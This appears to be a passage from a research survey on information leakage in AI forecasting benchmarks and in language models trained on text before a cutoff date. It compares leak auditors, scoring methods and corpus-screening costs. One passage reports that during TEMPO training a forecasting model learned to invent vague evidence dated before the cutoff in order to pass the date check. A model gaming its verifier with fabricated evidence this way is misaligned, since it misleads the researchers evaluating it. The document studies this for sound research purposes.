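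*TEMPO* sends up to 80 claims at a time to Gemini 3 Flash, along with their declared dates and a list of when different kinds of facts usually become public. A share price, for example, is public on the trading day, a court decision on the day of its release, and an American company's annual filing usually 60 to 90 days after its financial year ends. The model does not search the web. If a declared date is too early for that kind of fact, the model replaces it with the earliest realistic one, and otherwise it keeps the declared date.

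Zhang and colleagues first sort claims into nine categories. Two categories, including timeless definitions, are always safe. Two others, the outcome that the model is supposed to predict and the consequences of that outcome, always count as leaks. A claim that fits several categories goes into the most serious one. This sorting settles 30–50% of claims without a search.

A model judges whether each remaining claim has a plausible declared date. If the date is missing or implausible, a web search returns up to three results for that claim, and a second request extracts the earliest reliable publication date from them.

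In one example, the question is whether Elon Musk will face sanctions for his tweet about buying out Tesla, with a cutoff of 1 September 2018. The forecasting model cited seven facts. Three were events from August, and another three concerned Musk's settlement with the American financial regulator, which the model had dated to late August. The check redated the settlement facts to 29 September, after the cutoff, so they counted as leaks. The seventh fact, a $20 million fine, counted as a leak whatever its date because it revealed the outcome.

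The same example shows a weakness of sorting claims into categories before checking dates. Zhang and colleagues put the August events in the category for timeless definitions, which are not date-checked, although their table has a category for discrete events, which are. This did no harm because the events preceded the cutoff, but if the model had put an October event in that category, the event would have passed unchecked.

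The four procedures compare as follows.

| | El Lahib and colleagues | *OracleProto* filter | Zhang and colleagues | *TEMPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | A page or passages from it | A search result | A claim | A claim |
| Knows about the forecast | Question and answer | Nothing | Task and target outcome | Nothing |
| Can search the web | No | No | Yes | No |
| Returns | Score from 0 to 4 | Keep or drop | Category and date | Corrected date, if needed |
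| When unsure | No instruction | Drops the result | Takes the latest plausible date | Leaves the declared date |

### Showing or hiding the answer

Giving the auditor the resolved answer helps it recognise text that reveals the answer indirectly. Some questions in El Lahib and colleagues' study opened after gpt-oss-120b's training data ended, so the model could not have learned their outcomes in training. Without the answer, it would still recognise a result that a page stated outright, but it might miss an indirect remark or a column of figures that settled the question.

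*OracleProto* objects that an auditor given the answer may discard valid evidence that points to it, and cites as an example Agentic Time Machine, a forecasting system whose filter reads the resolved answer. In the bridge example, an article from January 2022 might report that work was months ahead of schedule. A forecaster is allowed to use that article, but an auditor told that the bridge opened on time could wrongly flag it as hindsight, especially if the page has no clear date.

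In a filter, this kind of error would remove articles that pointed to the right answer and keep those that pointed to the wrong one, making the forecasting model look worse than it is. El Lahib and colleagues don't filter, but they compare forecasts based on leaking pages with forecasts based on clean ones. If their auditor moves useful, permissible evidence out of the clean group, the clean forecasts get worse and the leaks appear more harmful than they are.

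Hiding the answer also has a drawback, because a filter that isn't given the question has no basis for treating the transport director's appointment differently from the toll headline. Neither El Lahib and colleagues nor *OracleProto* compared the same auditor with and without the answer, so their work doesn't show which problem is larger.

An auditor given only the question can still identify many decisive leaks. If the task is to predict Kevin Durant's next basketball contract, a claim that gives the contract's terms reveals the outcome, whatever the amount. Researchers could also split El Lahib and colleagues' two steps into separate requests, so that the model scans the page without the answer and receives it only to score what it found. This would require a second request for every page with a suspected leak.

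### What to do when the date is uncertain

Zhang and colleagues tell their checking model to use the latest plausible date when it is unsure, while *TEMPO* uses the earliest realistic date when it makes a correction. Suppose a forecasting model claims that a company's revenue rose 12% in the third quarter of 2019 and dates this to 30 September, the last day of the quarter. That date is too early, because companies usually report their results one to two months after a quarter ends. If the cutoff is 15 November, *TEMPO*'s rule could move the date to late October, before the cutoff, while Zhang and colleagues' rule could move it to late November, after the cutoff.

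| Rule | Date | Verdict | Wrong if the company reported on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest plausible date | 30 November | Leak | 7 November |
| Earliest realistic date | 31 October | Clean | 20 November |

The second rule therefore risks missing leaks. *TEMPO* increases that risk by passing undated claims and by keeping a declared date unless it is clearly too early.

This leniency is risky because the forecasting model supplies the dates, and *TEMPO* uses the verdicts to train that model. In an early version of the training, the model learned to invent vague, safe-sounding evidence with dates before the cutoff. Later versions also rewarded the model for citing its evidence, listing more of it and reasoning longer, but the date check still doesn't establish whether a claim is true.

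*TEMPO* also tested for false positives, using questions whose answers were published after February 2026, by which time the training data of both its models had ended. The models could not have known the outcomes, so any flagged claim was presumably a false positive. The verifier flagged at most 0.7% of claims, which is reassuring about obvious cases. But one model's training data ended around March 2025, so probably few of its claims had dates close to the information cutoff, where the choice of rule matters most. The test also contained no real leaks, so it could not measure how many the verifier misses.

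The stricter rule can also miss leaks, because it applies only when the checking model detects its own uncertainty. In the Durant example, the cutoff was 23 June 2019, and the news of his contract came out on 30 June. The forecasting model cited reports from "late June 2019". The latest date that fits this description is 30 June, so the claim should have counted as a leak. The checking model with web search flagged it, but the version without web search did not.

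An audit could also apply both rules and report a range. If 6 of 200 claims leak using their earliest plausible dates and 15 leak using their latest, the leakage rate is between 3% and 7.5%, provided the true dates fall within those limits.

### Relying only on the supplied text

*OracleProto* instructs its filter to judge the text it is given without using its own knowledge. A model that dates events from memory may produce a false date, whereas a reviewer can check a verdict based on the text by reading that text. The filter's own knowledge would have been of limited use here anyway, because the benchmark's questions resolved between March and September 2026 and one of the filter models dates from April of that year.

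Some leaks carry no date, which makes them harder for the *OracleProto* filter to catch. Suppose a page says that the Karlsund Bridge carries 9,000 cars a day. El Lahib and colleagues' auditor could recognise this as later information because the question's background describes the bridge as unfinished. The *OracleProto* filter has no such background, and nothing in the sentence suggests a later date. Its instruction to drop doubtful results doesn't solve the problem, because a model that treated every undated sentence as doubtful would drop almost every page. *OracleProto* acknowledges that the filter can miss claims whose timing is only implicit.

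A checking model that relies on its own knowledge can miss post-cutoff claims. Zhang and colleagues asked a model to rank five healthcare stocks as of 1 December 2019, before the public knew about COVID-19. A checking model without web search removed the claims that mentioned the pandemic or the January 2020 announcement of Moderna's vaccine candidate. It let through a claim that Moderna was trading at about $100 a share and another that alluded to vaccine development as a "catalyst". Sources dated the first to January 2020 and the second to March. The share price was also wrong, since Moderna traded at around $20 that winter, but the prompt covers only when a claim became public and explicitly excludes checking whether it is true.

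A web search can supply dates without relying on the model's memory, but auditing a large dataset this way could take many searches. *TEMPO* estimates that Zhang and colleagues' system needs about ten searches per forecast. If each of the 73,000 pages in El Lahib and colleagues' audit contained ten claims to check, at one search per claim, the audit would need 730,000 searches.

These searches also have to run without a date limit, because the checking model can't find out when something became public if it sees only early pages. So the results will often contain information that the forecasting model must not have. In *TEMPO*'s version, only the checking model reads the results. The forecasting model gets a plain list of facts to avoid, without dates, corrections or reasons.

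## How much a leak matters

In the bridge example, the transport director's appointment is a leak, but it doesn't help anyone predict the opening. Counting leaks therefore doesn't measure how much they change a test's result.

To measure that change, most of these studies use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability of "yes", and y is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it is no. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Researchers then average the scores over all questions.

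Suppose an event happens, and a forecaster with only permitted evidence had given it a 40% chance. The score is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score drops to 0.09. Going half the distance removes three quarters of the error, because the score squares it. Zhang and Stadie give the general formula:

improvement = b × w(2 − w)

If a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome, the Brier score falls from b to (1 − w)²b. Even a w of 0.3 reduces the score by 51%. But if the forecaster had already given a 95% probability to an event that happened, b is only 0.0025, so learning the answer can't improve the score by more than that.

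A test of the formula on leaks in training data compared two copies of a Qwen model trained on the same documents, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest. The formula fitted most groups of questions but overestimated the gain on the hardest ones.

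### The severity scale

El Lahib and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 4 to rate how much a page's post-cutoff information would help a forecaster. The table applies the scale to the question of whether another state would join NATO before 2024, with a cutoff of 18 November 2021. The first four examples are illustrations, and the last comes from a page in the study.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
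| 0 | No post-cutoff information, or none that is relevant | An advertisement for a phone released in 2023 |
| 1 | On the topic, but no help | NATO extended its secretary general's term in March 2022 |
| 2 | A vague hint | A 2022 article mentions growing support for membership in Finland |
| 3 | Strong evidence, or a decisive answer to part of the question | NATO leaders invited Finland and Sweden to join in June 2022 |
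| 4 | Reveals the answer, directly or by calculation | Finland joined NATO in 2023 |

The scores only rank the leaks, so a 4 is not twice as harmful as a 2. Information scored 0 or 1 should not change a forecast.

An omission can score 3 at most, even in a comprehensive source. For example, CNN's US–Iran timeline lists no war, but its compilers may have left something out or defined war differently from the forecasting question. El Lahib and colleagues therefore didn't want to treat the inference that no war occurred as certain.

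This cap probably lowers the number of pages that score 4. Many forecasting questions are about whether something will happen, and when it doesn't, few pages contain an explicit statement that it didn't.

### What date-filtered searches returned

El Lahib and colleagues had a model write 10 to 20 search queries for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They ran the queries on Google with its "before" filter and on DuckDuckGo with its date range. Google returned 38,879 pages. DuckDuckGo returned 34,454, with usable results for 389 of the questions.

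| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any post-cutoff information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page scored 1 or higher | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| … scored 2 or higher | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| … scored 3 or higher (a major leak) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| … scored 4 (the answer itself) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The percentages for questions are high partly because the researchers collected about 100 pages for each one. A forecasting system that read only the first ten would probably encounter fewer leaks. False positives also raise these percentages, since one wrongly flagged page is enough to count a question as having a leak.

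The study describes four ways later information reached the results: updates to old pages, related content shown beside an old article, wrong dates and omissions. A wrongly dated page about candidates in the 2020 US election mentions Finland joining NATO.

A page can give away an answer by what it omits, but that doesn't explain how the page got past the filter. The CNN timeline's web address contains the date June 2025, so even a simple check of the address would have caught it. El Lahib and colleagues don't report how common each route was, so it's hard to know which fix would help most.

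Leaks were less common for recent cutoffs, probably because pages for older questions have had more time to change. On Google, 46.3% of the pages for 2021 cutoffs contained post-cutoff information, compared with 46.5% for 2022, 34.5% for 2023 and 26.6% for 2025. The dataset had no questions from 2024. DuckDuckGo's figures were similar. More than half of the Google pages were for 2025 questions, so a benchmark of 2021 questions would probably have a rate well above the overall 33%.

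Tao, Li and Fan found in *ForecastGym* (2026) that a recent cutoff still offers limited protection. In September 2026 they recorded search results for prediction-market questions that were still open. Once the outcomes were known, they repeated searches for 60 of the questions using the search services' date filters. A model with access to the outcomes judged whether the results revealed them.

Although at most about two months had passed, the filtered results nearly stated the outcome for 43%, 60% or 92% of questions, depending on the service. The same model flagged 10% of questions in the recordings made beforehand. Most of those flags were false alarms or concerned facts that were already public, so the other percentages are probably somewhat too high.

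### Forecasts from clean and leaking pages

El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, giving it different groups of the Google pages. The model's training data ended before these questions opened. Each question had at least one page that scored 4.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
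| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Score 0, no post-cutoff information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

With clean pages, the model did no better than with no pages, and barely better than if it had answered 50% every time. With pages scored 3 or 4, about five on average, its mean Brier score fell from 0.242 to 0.108.

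The mean score was still oddly high, at 0.129, when the model had pages that supposedly reveal the answer. The median of 0.014 corresponds to giving the right outcome a probability of about 88%, so the model must have done badly on a minority of questions. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that the pages scored 3 provided context that helped the model interpret the others. The forecasting prompt may also have made the model cautious, since it included a warning that snippets could mislead and advice to give extra weight to the status quo. Or some pages scored 4 may not have revealed the answer.

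The experiment shows how much leaks can help a forecaster, but not how much they have inflated published backtests. It included only questions with a page that scored 4, and it gave the model the leaking pages without the dozens of clean ones that a real search would also return. The same model served as auditor and forecaster, so it may have misread some pages in the same way in both roles.

Tao and colleagues made a more realistic comparison by using whole sets of search results. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.224 with results that the search service Tavily returned before the outcomes were known. When the team repeated the same queries on Tavily afterwards, with the date filter on, the score improved to 0.137. With filtered results from two other services, the score was 0.080 for Exa and 0.194 for Serper, but the Serper score was not significantly better than the original 0.224.

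The prediction markets scored 0.176 on the full set of 144 questions, and no model using live evidence beat them. A backtest with leaking results could therefore make a model look better than the market when it is worse.

### What changes when a model filters the results

Another way to estimate the effect of leaks is to filter them out and see how far the scores fall. *OracleProto* did this with 300 questions and four models. Each model answered every question three times without search, three times with date-limited search, and three times with date-limited search plus the model filter. Both search conditions used the same saved results, so changes to the web could not affect the comparison. Scores run from 0 to 100, with harder types of question weighted more heavily. Random guessing would score about 34.

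| Model | No search | Date limit only | Date limit and filter | Drop caused by filter | Results kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 72.5 | 56.1 | 16.35 | 42.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 73.2 | 58.1 | 15.12 | 40.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 73.4 | 60.8 | 12.65 | 40.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 72.0 | 58.9 | 13.10 | 42.6% |

The filter lowered scores by 12.65 to 16.35 points. In the paper's main benchmark, which filtered results for every configuration, only 11.0 points separated the best and worst of 27 model configurations. The two experiments ran under somewhat different conditions, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Judging by these differences, though, a weak model tested with only a date limit could appear to beat a strong model tested with a filter.

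Leaks may also hide differences between models tested under the same conditions, because a weaker forecaster can copy an answer from a page as easily as a stronger one can. The four models' scores spanned 1.4 points with the date limit alone and 4.7 points with the filter, although gaps this small are uncertain with 300 questions.

The filter also removed permitted material, so the drop in scores doesn't measure leakage alone. Tao and colleagues' judge found post-cutoff information in 18% of Tavily's date-filtered results, while the filter in *OracleProto*, which also searched with Tavily, discarded nearly 60%. The questions and criteria differed, but the gap suggests that many of the discarded results were clean.

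*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) calls this over-blocking and says that it lowers scores for the wrong reason. The paper also describes the opposite error, in which a filter let through a headline with a weekend's box-office results even though the page's URL contained a date after the cutoff. Missed leaks make the drop in scores too small, and over-blocking makes it too large. *OracleProto* had no condition that removed an equal number of clean results at random, which could have separated out the effect of over-blocking.

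### Weighting claims by their influence

Zhang and colleagues estimate how much each leaked claim contributes to a forecast. They use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are the claims behind a forecast. The researchers give the model different subsets of the claims and record how good each resulting forecast is. A claim's Shapley value, φ, is the average change when that claim joins the others, taken over every possible order. The leakage rate is then

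Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

where ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i is a leak and 0 if it isn't.

As a made-up example, take the question of whether the Karlsund Bridge will open before 2024, with a cutoff of 1 March 2022. A model predicts that it will and cites three claims:

- A: In January 2022 the builder expected to open the bridge in late 2023 (clean).
- B: A crane placed the last deck section in June 2023 (leak).
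- C: By February 2022 the builder had finished every stage on time (clean).

Suppose that claim A alone improves the forecast by 12 points over one made with no claims, B alone by 30, and C alone by 9. A and B together improve it by 36, which is less than 12 + 30 because they partly overlap. A and C together improve it by 21, B and C by 39, and all three by 45. The table shows what each claim adds in each of the six possible orders.

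| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 24 | 9 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 24 | 9 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 30 | 9 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 30 | 9 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 24 | 9 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 30 | 9 |
| Average (φ) | 9 | 27 | 9 |

The leakage rate is 27 / (9 + 27 + 9) = 60%, although only one claim in three is a leak. If B had instead been about the transport director and added nothing in any order, the rate would have been 0%.

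Three claims have eight subsets, and each additional claim doubles the number. So Zhang and colleagues test every subset for forecasts with up to eight claims, and sample at most 1,200 subsets for forecasts with more claims.

The researchers measured leakage rates for three models on 827 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. Forecasts made without search had rates of 0.2–0.6%. These can't be real memories of the outcomes, and the researchers attribute them to invented claims that happened to have late dates. Date-filtered search raised the rates to 16.7–18.5%. TimeSPEC, which discards leaked claims and bases its forecasts on the rest, lowered them to 2.7–4.2%.

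The effect on performance varied with the task. The next table compares date-filtered search with TimeSPEC for one model, Qwen3.5-35B. The maximum score is 1 for every task, but each task is scored with a different measure, so the gaps are not directly comparable across tasks.

| Task | Leakage rate, search | Leakage rate, TimeSPEC | Performance, search | Performance, TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
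| US Supreme Court rulings | 32.5% | 5.9% | 0.835 | 0.818 |
| Basketball salaries | 61.7% | 12.8% | 0.889 | 0.695 |
| Share-price rankings | 73.3% | 12.2% | 0.724 | 0.613 |

In the court cases, leaks accounted for about a third of the influence, but TimeSPEC did almost as well without most of them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because earlier rulings and legal texts already give good guidance. Someone ranking shares in December 2019, just before the pandemic, had no comparable guidance.

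A high leakage rate therefore doesn't imply a large gain. In one appeal over disability benefits, all five of a model's claims described a ruling from after the cutoff, so the rate was 100%. The model gave the claimant no chance of winning, and she lost, so its Brier score was a perfect 0. TimeSPEC gave her a 15% chance without knowing the ruling and scored 0.0225, so the leaks had improved the score by very little. The rate would also count a leak that misled the model. And it covers only the claims a model writes down, so it misses post-cutoff knowledge that the model used without mentioning it.

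Conversely, a modest leakage rate can accompany a large change in the forecast. For Kevin Durant's 2019 contract, a model predicted $41.0 million a year, and the true figure was $41.06 million. One of the model's five claims was the contract itself, which accounted for 22% of the influence. TimeSPEC excluded the contract and predicted $29.5 million. But the first forecast's clean claims included a league maximum of about $39.9 million, so someone using only permitted evidence could have come much closer than TimeSPEC did. Zhang and colleagues call TimeSPEC's larger error honest, but losing the leak doesn't explain all of it.

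## Auditing the text a model is trained on

An auditor that reads web pages for a forecasting test can look for facts that bear on one question. An audit of a training corpus has no such question to narrow the search, and the model can learn from post-cutoff text anywhere in the corpus. Corpus builders therefore start by sorting documents by date, and how well this works depends on which date they have for each document.

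For recent web text, model builders can use the date the page was copied. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, using text from Common Crawl, a web archive that records when it copied each page. A page copied in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it can't report events from 2016, because the archived copy, unlike a live page, doesn't change afterwards. Yan and colleagues round the dates to the year, so the 2019 model is the safe choice for a backtest with a cutoff in June 2020.

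Old books and newspapers have no such record. People who build datasets from them rely on library catalogues, and the catalogue date may not be the date of the text on the page.

### How later text gets into a historical corpus

*A Language Model from 1913* presents TypewriterLM, which has a training cutoff of 1913 and a corpus of 54 billion tokens, 97.7% of them from volumes in Harvard Library's collections. The catalogue's main date is the year of printing for a single book, but it may be the year the series began for a journal or other series. If a series began before the cutoff, the date filter could therefore let in its volumes from any later year.

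The developers noticed this because the model described events from after its cutoff. It dated the founding of Czecho-Slovakia to 1918, and they traced the answer to a probable source in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The passage they found also refers to fair-housing legislation, which Congress passed in 1968, so the volume dates from at least 55 years after the cutoff.

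Literary catalogues have a similar problem, because they often classify the work or its author instead of the edition. *Wieszcz-XIX*, the Polish corpus with a cutoff at the end of 1918, took some of its text from a library that sorts works by literary period. A check after training found 90 documents certainly from after 1918, or 0.04% of the corpus, including 79 translations still in copyright and 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. The figure rises to 0.38% if every translation whose translator lived past 1918 is counted, along with every other work whose author did, and this is an upper limit for this source.

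A correctly dated book can contain modern additions besides introductions and footnotes. Libraries add ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and notes about donors, and digitisation adds web addresses. A stamp contains little information about later events, but a model may still learn it. One model trained on London texts from 1800–1875 produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

Transcription can also add later information. Conventional text-recognition software makes many mistakes on old print. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on its output reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing, or 70% after simple automatic cleaning. Newer systems based on vision-language models are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts that aren't on the page, presumably because they fill in unclear passages with wording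 that is likely in modern text. A catalogue check wouldn't find such an insertion, since the book and its date are genuine. Someone would have to compare the transcription with the scan. Levine and colleagues are developing their own recognition system for old documents.

Recognition errors can also make clean text look as if it was written after the cutoff. In the Polish corpus, the year 1289 in an encyclopedia entry became 1989. Genuine documents also mention future years, as when a loan from 1908 has repayments until 1968.

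### What each project checked

Talkie's word-sequence classifier judged each document as a whole, which may be part of the reason the model learned about the New Deal. A two-page modern introduction contributes few of the word sequences in a 400-page book, so the classifier could miss it. Levine and colleagues don't identify the documents that taught the model about the New Deal, so this explanation is unconfirmed. Judging whole documents also forces the builder to keep or discard the entire book when removing the two pages would be enough.

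TypewriterLM's developers used fixed rules to delete stamps, web addresses, publishers' details and editors' credits. The rules remove known kinds of additions from otherwise old documents, so they could not detect a volume of congressional records from the wrong century.

The rules for *Wieszcz-XIX* exclude any document containing a word such as "hitler" or "gestapo". A less reliable word, such as "komputer", excludes a document only if at least half of certain word forms have the spelling that became standard in 1918. Years after 1918 also need support from the spelling, so 249 documents with many late years but old spelling stayed in the corpus and went onto a published review list. The checks removed 3,733 documents, 418 of them duplicates. Afterwards no document contained any of the strongest markers, but the rule guarantees this, so it is little evidence about leaks without those words.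 A separate check of where files came from found 13 scans that catalogue dates had not flagged, all from collections that lend modern editions.

After pretraining, developers turn a model into a chatbot by training it on example requests and answers, called instruction data. Present-day people or models usually write these examples, so the examples can introduce post-cutoff knowledge even if the pretraining text contained none.

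TypewriterLM's developers dealt with this by restricting vocabulary. They built each answer from a passage in an old document, and a program accepted it only if every word belonged to

V(p) ∪ A

where V(p) is the set of words in the passage p, and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Numbers also had to appear in the passage. The rule keeps out "television" and the modern phrasing that a present-day model would add, but it trusts the passage. If the passage comes from a misdated journal, its later words and dates pass. The rule also covers only the answers. Claude Opus wrote the questions for a first set of 1,000 examples, which people reviewed for later knowledge, and a version of the 1913 model wrote those for a second set of 287,860.

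Two other projects used language models to check their instruction data. Yan and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label each general-purpose example as time-sensitive or not, and removed 25,547 of 120,871 examples, or 21%. The model didn't compare the examples with a cutoff, so this figure is not a leakage rate. One discarded example was a request for the script of a *Friends* episode that aired in 2001, well before the earliest cutoff of 2013. The same Llama model also wrote answers to dated financial questions for each year's training. Its own training data runs to December 2023, so those answers could have exposed the 2013 model to later information.

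He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, came closer to a leak audit when they prepared instruction data for ChronoGPT, a series of models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. They used GPT-4.1 to flag anything that appeared after 1999, or that existed earlier but became important only afterwards. For each example, it returned a label, a confidence score from 0 to 10 and any suspect term. The researchers kept only the examples that GPT-4.1 labelled clean with a confidence of 10, and used these roughly 425,000 examples for every model in the series.

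The prompt told GPT-4.1 to give low-quality conversations and doubtful cases the same label as leaks. This is a cautious way to build a dataset, but the labels would be a poor measure of leakage. The prompt also named "Tesla" as a strong sign of later text, so GPT-4.1 could mislabel a conversation about Nikola Tesla.

For the pretraining text in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) relied on publication dates and a classifier that rates educational quality. In their later paper, they acknowledge that scanned print may carry wrong dates. Ranke-4B is a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth report training each model only on texts available before its cutoff, but they don't describe how they checked this.

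| Project | Screening of the pretraining text | Model auditor on the pretraining text? | Screening of the instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | Dates and a word-sequence classifier | No | Built mainly from old reference books; no model audit described |
| TypewriterLM | Dates and fixed rules | No | Vocabulary rule, with human review of a small set |
| DatedGPT | Crawl dates | No | Llama 3.3 70B |
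| ChronoGPT | Publication dates and a quality classifier | No | GPT-4.1 |
| *Wieszcz-XIX* | Catalogue checks, word lists and hand reading | No | Has no instruction data |
| Ranke-4B | Publication dates | Not stated | Not stated |

So five of the six projects do not describe using a language model to audit their pretraining text, and it is unclear whether the sixth did. The two projects that used a model auditor applied it to instruction data, which is much smaller than the pretraining text. DatedGPT's training on instruction data, for example, used about 1% as many tokens as its pretraining.

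### The cost of reading everything

Suppose a small model costs $0.029 per million input tokens. Reading TypewriterLM's corpus once would then cost

54,000 million-token units × $0.029 = $1,566

With a stronger model at $5 per million, the same scan would cost $270,000.

The actual cost would be higher, because every request must include the auditor's instructions. If each chunk has 2,000 tokens, the corpus has 27 million chunks. Instructions of 1,000 tokens would increase the input by half, raising the two figures to about $2,350 and $405,000, excluding the cost of the model's replies. Token counts also vary between models. The *Wieszcz-XIX* corpus has 6.75 billion tokens with its own vocabulary of 8,000 word pieces, but would have 5.36 billion with a vocabulary of 32,000.

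Even the cheap scan can cost more than training. At $0.029 per million tokens, scanning the Polish corpus would cost about $196, while training all three models on it cost about $104.

A two-stage audit would avoid most of the expense. A cheap model reads every chunk, and a stronger one rereads only the chunks that the first flags. The next table compares a narrow and a wide first screen on 27 million chunks, assuming that 0.5% contain a leak and using invented error rates. The narrow screen catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 2% of clean chunks, while the wide screen catches 98% and wrongly flags 10%. With either screen, the stronger model confirms 95% of the leaks it rereads and wrongly confirms 5% of the clean chunks it rereads.

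| | Narrow screen | Wide screen |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks sent to the stronger model | 658,800 | 2,818,800 |
| Total cost, without instructions or replies | about $8,150 | about $29,750 |
| Leaks found, out of 135,000 | 115,425 (85.5%) | 125,685 (93.1%) |
| Clean chunks removed by mistake | 26,865 | 134,325 |

The narrow version costs about 3% as much as a full scan with the stronger model. It misses 19,575 leaks, of which 13,500 never reach the stronger model, so improving that model wouldn't recover them. A builder who mainly wants a clean corpus should therefore prefer the wide version, which discards more clean text, but still only 0.5% of the corpus.

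The calculation treats each chunk separately, but leaks from a misdated volume come in groups. If 1 in 20 chunks of such a volume contains a datable later fact, and the auditor catches 80% of them, each chunk has a 4% chance of exposing the volume. The chance of at least one correct flag is 1 − 0.96⁶⁰, or 91%, after 60 chunks and over 99.9% after 200. One confirmed leak of this kind is enough reason to check the title page and remove the whole volume. A modern footnote in an old book gives the auditor only one chance to catch it, so footnotes are a better reason than misdated journals for reading every chunk.

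### Testing the trained model

Researchers can also look for leaks by testing what the finished model knows. One method measures how surprising it finds descriptions of dated events:

surprise = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes

P(text) is the probability that the model assigns to an event's description. It should usually be higher if the model was trained on text about the event. In *A Language Model from 1913*, the untuned TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events up to its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, where a higher figure means the text was harder to predict. Levine and colleagues saw a similar rise for talkie on nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature, steepest for the 1950s and 1960s. Yan and colleagues found that news headlines became steadily harder for their 2020 model to predict, starting around 2020.

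These results are good evidence that the cutoffs work in general, but an average over hundreds of events can hide a few that leaked. The choice of test words also matters. The largest *Wieszcz-XIX* model scored 3.95 bits per byte on 14 modern terms and 0.89 on period terms. Some of the modern terms came from the list used to exclude documents, which partly guaranteed high scores on them. A second set of 14 words that were never on the list, including those for penicillin, radar and helicopter, scored 4.00, so the exclusion list does not explain the high scores. But the Polish phrase for "Second World War" scored only 0.73, because each of its words was ordinary in 1900. Like word lists, the method can miss later ideas expressed in old vocabulary.

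Questioning the model directly can reveal individual leaks. TypewriterLM's developers took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries and removed those whose descriptions contained a year. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then answered questions about the rest, and the developers kept the 1,744 that it knew and dated correctly. Each historical model had to explain what an event was and give its year.

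Gemini graded the answers by two standards. The strict standard required the correct year and some correct information beyond the question's wording. The relaxed standard required only the extra information. Correct answers about events after the cutoff count as signs of a leak.

| Model | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
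| talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, smaller instruction set | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TypewriterLM's 0.1% is one event out of 1,168, and its 0.6% is about seven. Some of the seven may be lucky guesses, since the relaxed standard doesn't require a year.

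TimeCapsuleLLM looks like the cleanest model here, but it also recalls almost nothing from its own period. Even if a tenth of the 1,350 later events in its test had leaked into its corpus, it would be expected to answer fewer than one of those 135 correctly if it recalled them at the same 0.5% rate as permitted events.

A rough correction divides the later score by the earlier one. For TypewriterLM with the larger instruction set, the relaxed scores give 0.6 / 20.3, or about 3% of later events in the corpus. For talkie, the result is 0.9 / 53.3, or 1.7%. The correction assumes that a model learns leaked events as well as permitted ones. It probably learns them less well, because a leaked event may appear in only one stray volume. That would make these estimates too low, though lucky guesses raise them.

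Such a test can also miss a lot. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, yet it met the strict standard on none of the 1,025 events after 1930, a score of 0.0%.

The same caution applies to ChronoGPT. In a test by He and colleagues, each version completed a list of American presidents and six sentences about major events, such as the outbreak of SARS in 2003. No version gave a correct answer about anything after its cutoff, and the researchers conclude that there is no evidence of leakage. But every version from 2015 to 2024 answered "George W." for the president who took office in 2009, although Barack Obama's presidency fell well within their training data. Their failure to name later presidents is therefore weak evidence that their training data contains no text from after the cutoff.

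Testing the model, unlike reading the corpus, shows what the model learned. It also gave TypewriterLM's developers specific facts to trace, which led them to the misdated journals. But developers can run the test only after paying to train the model. A small trial model would be cheaper, but it would probably recall too little for the test to be useful.

### Searching for test questions

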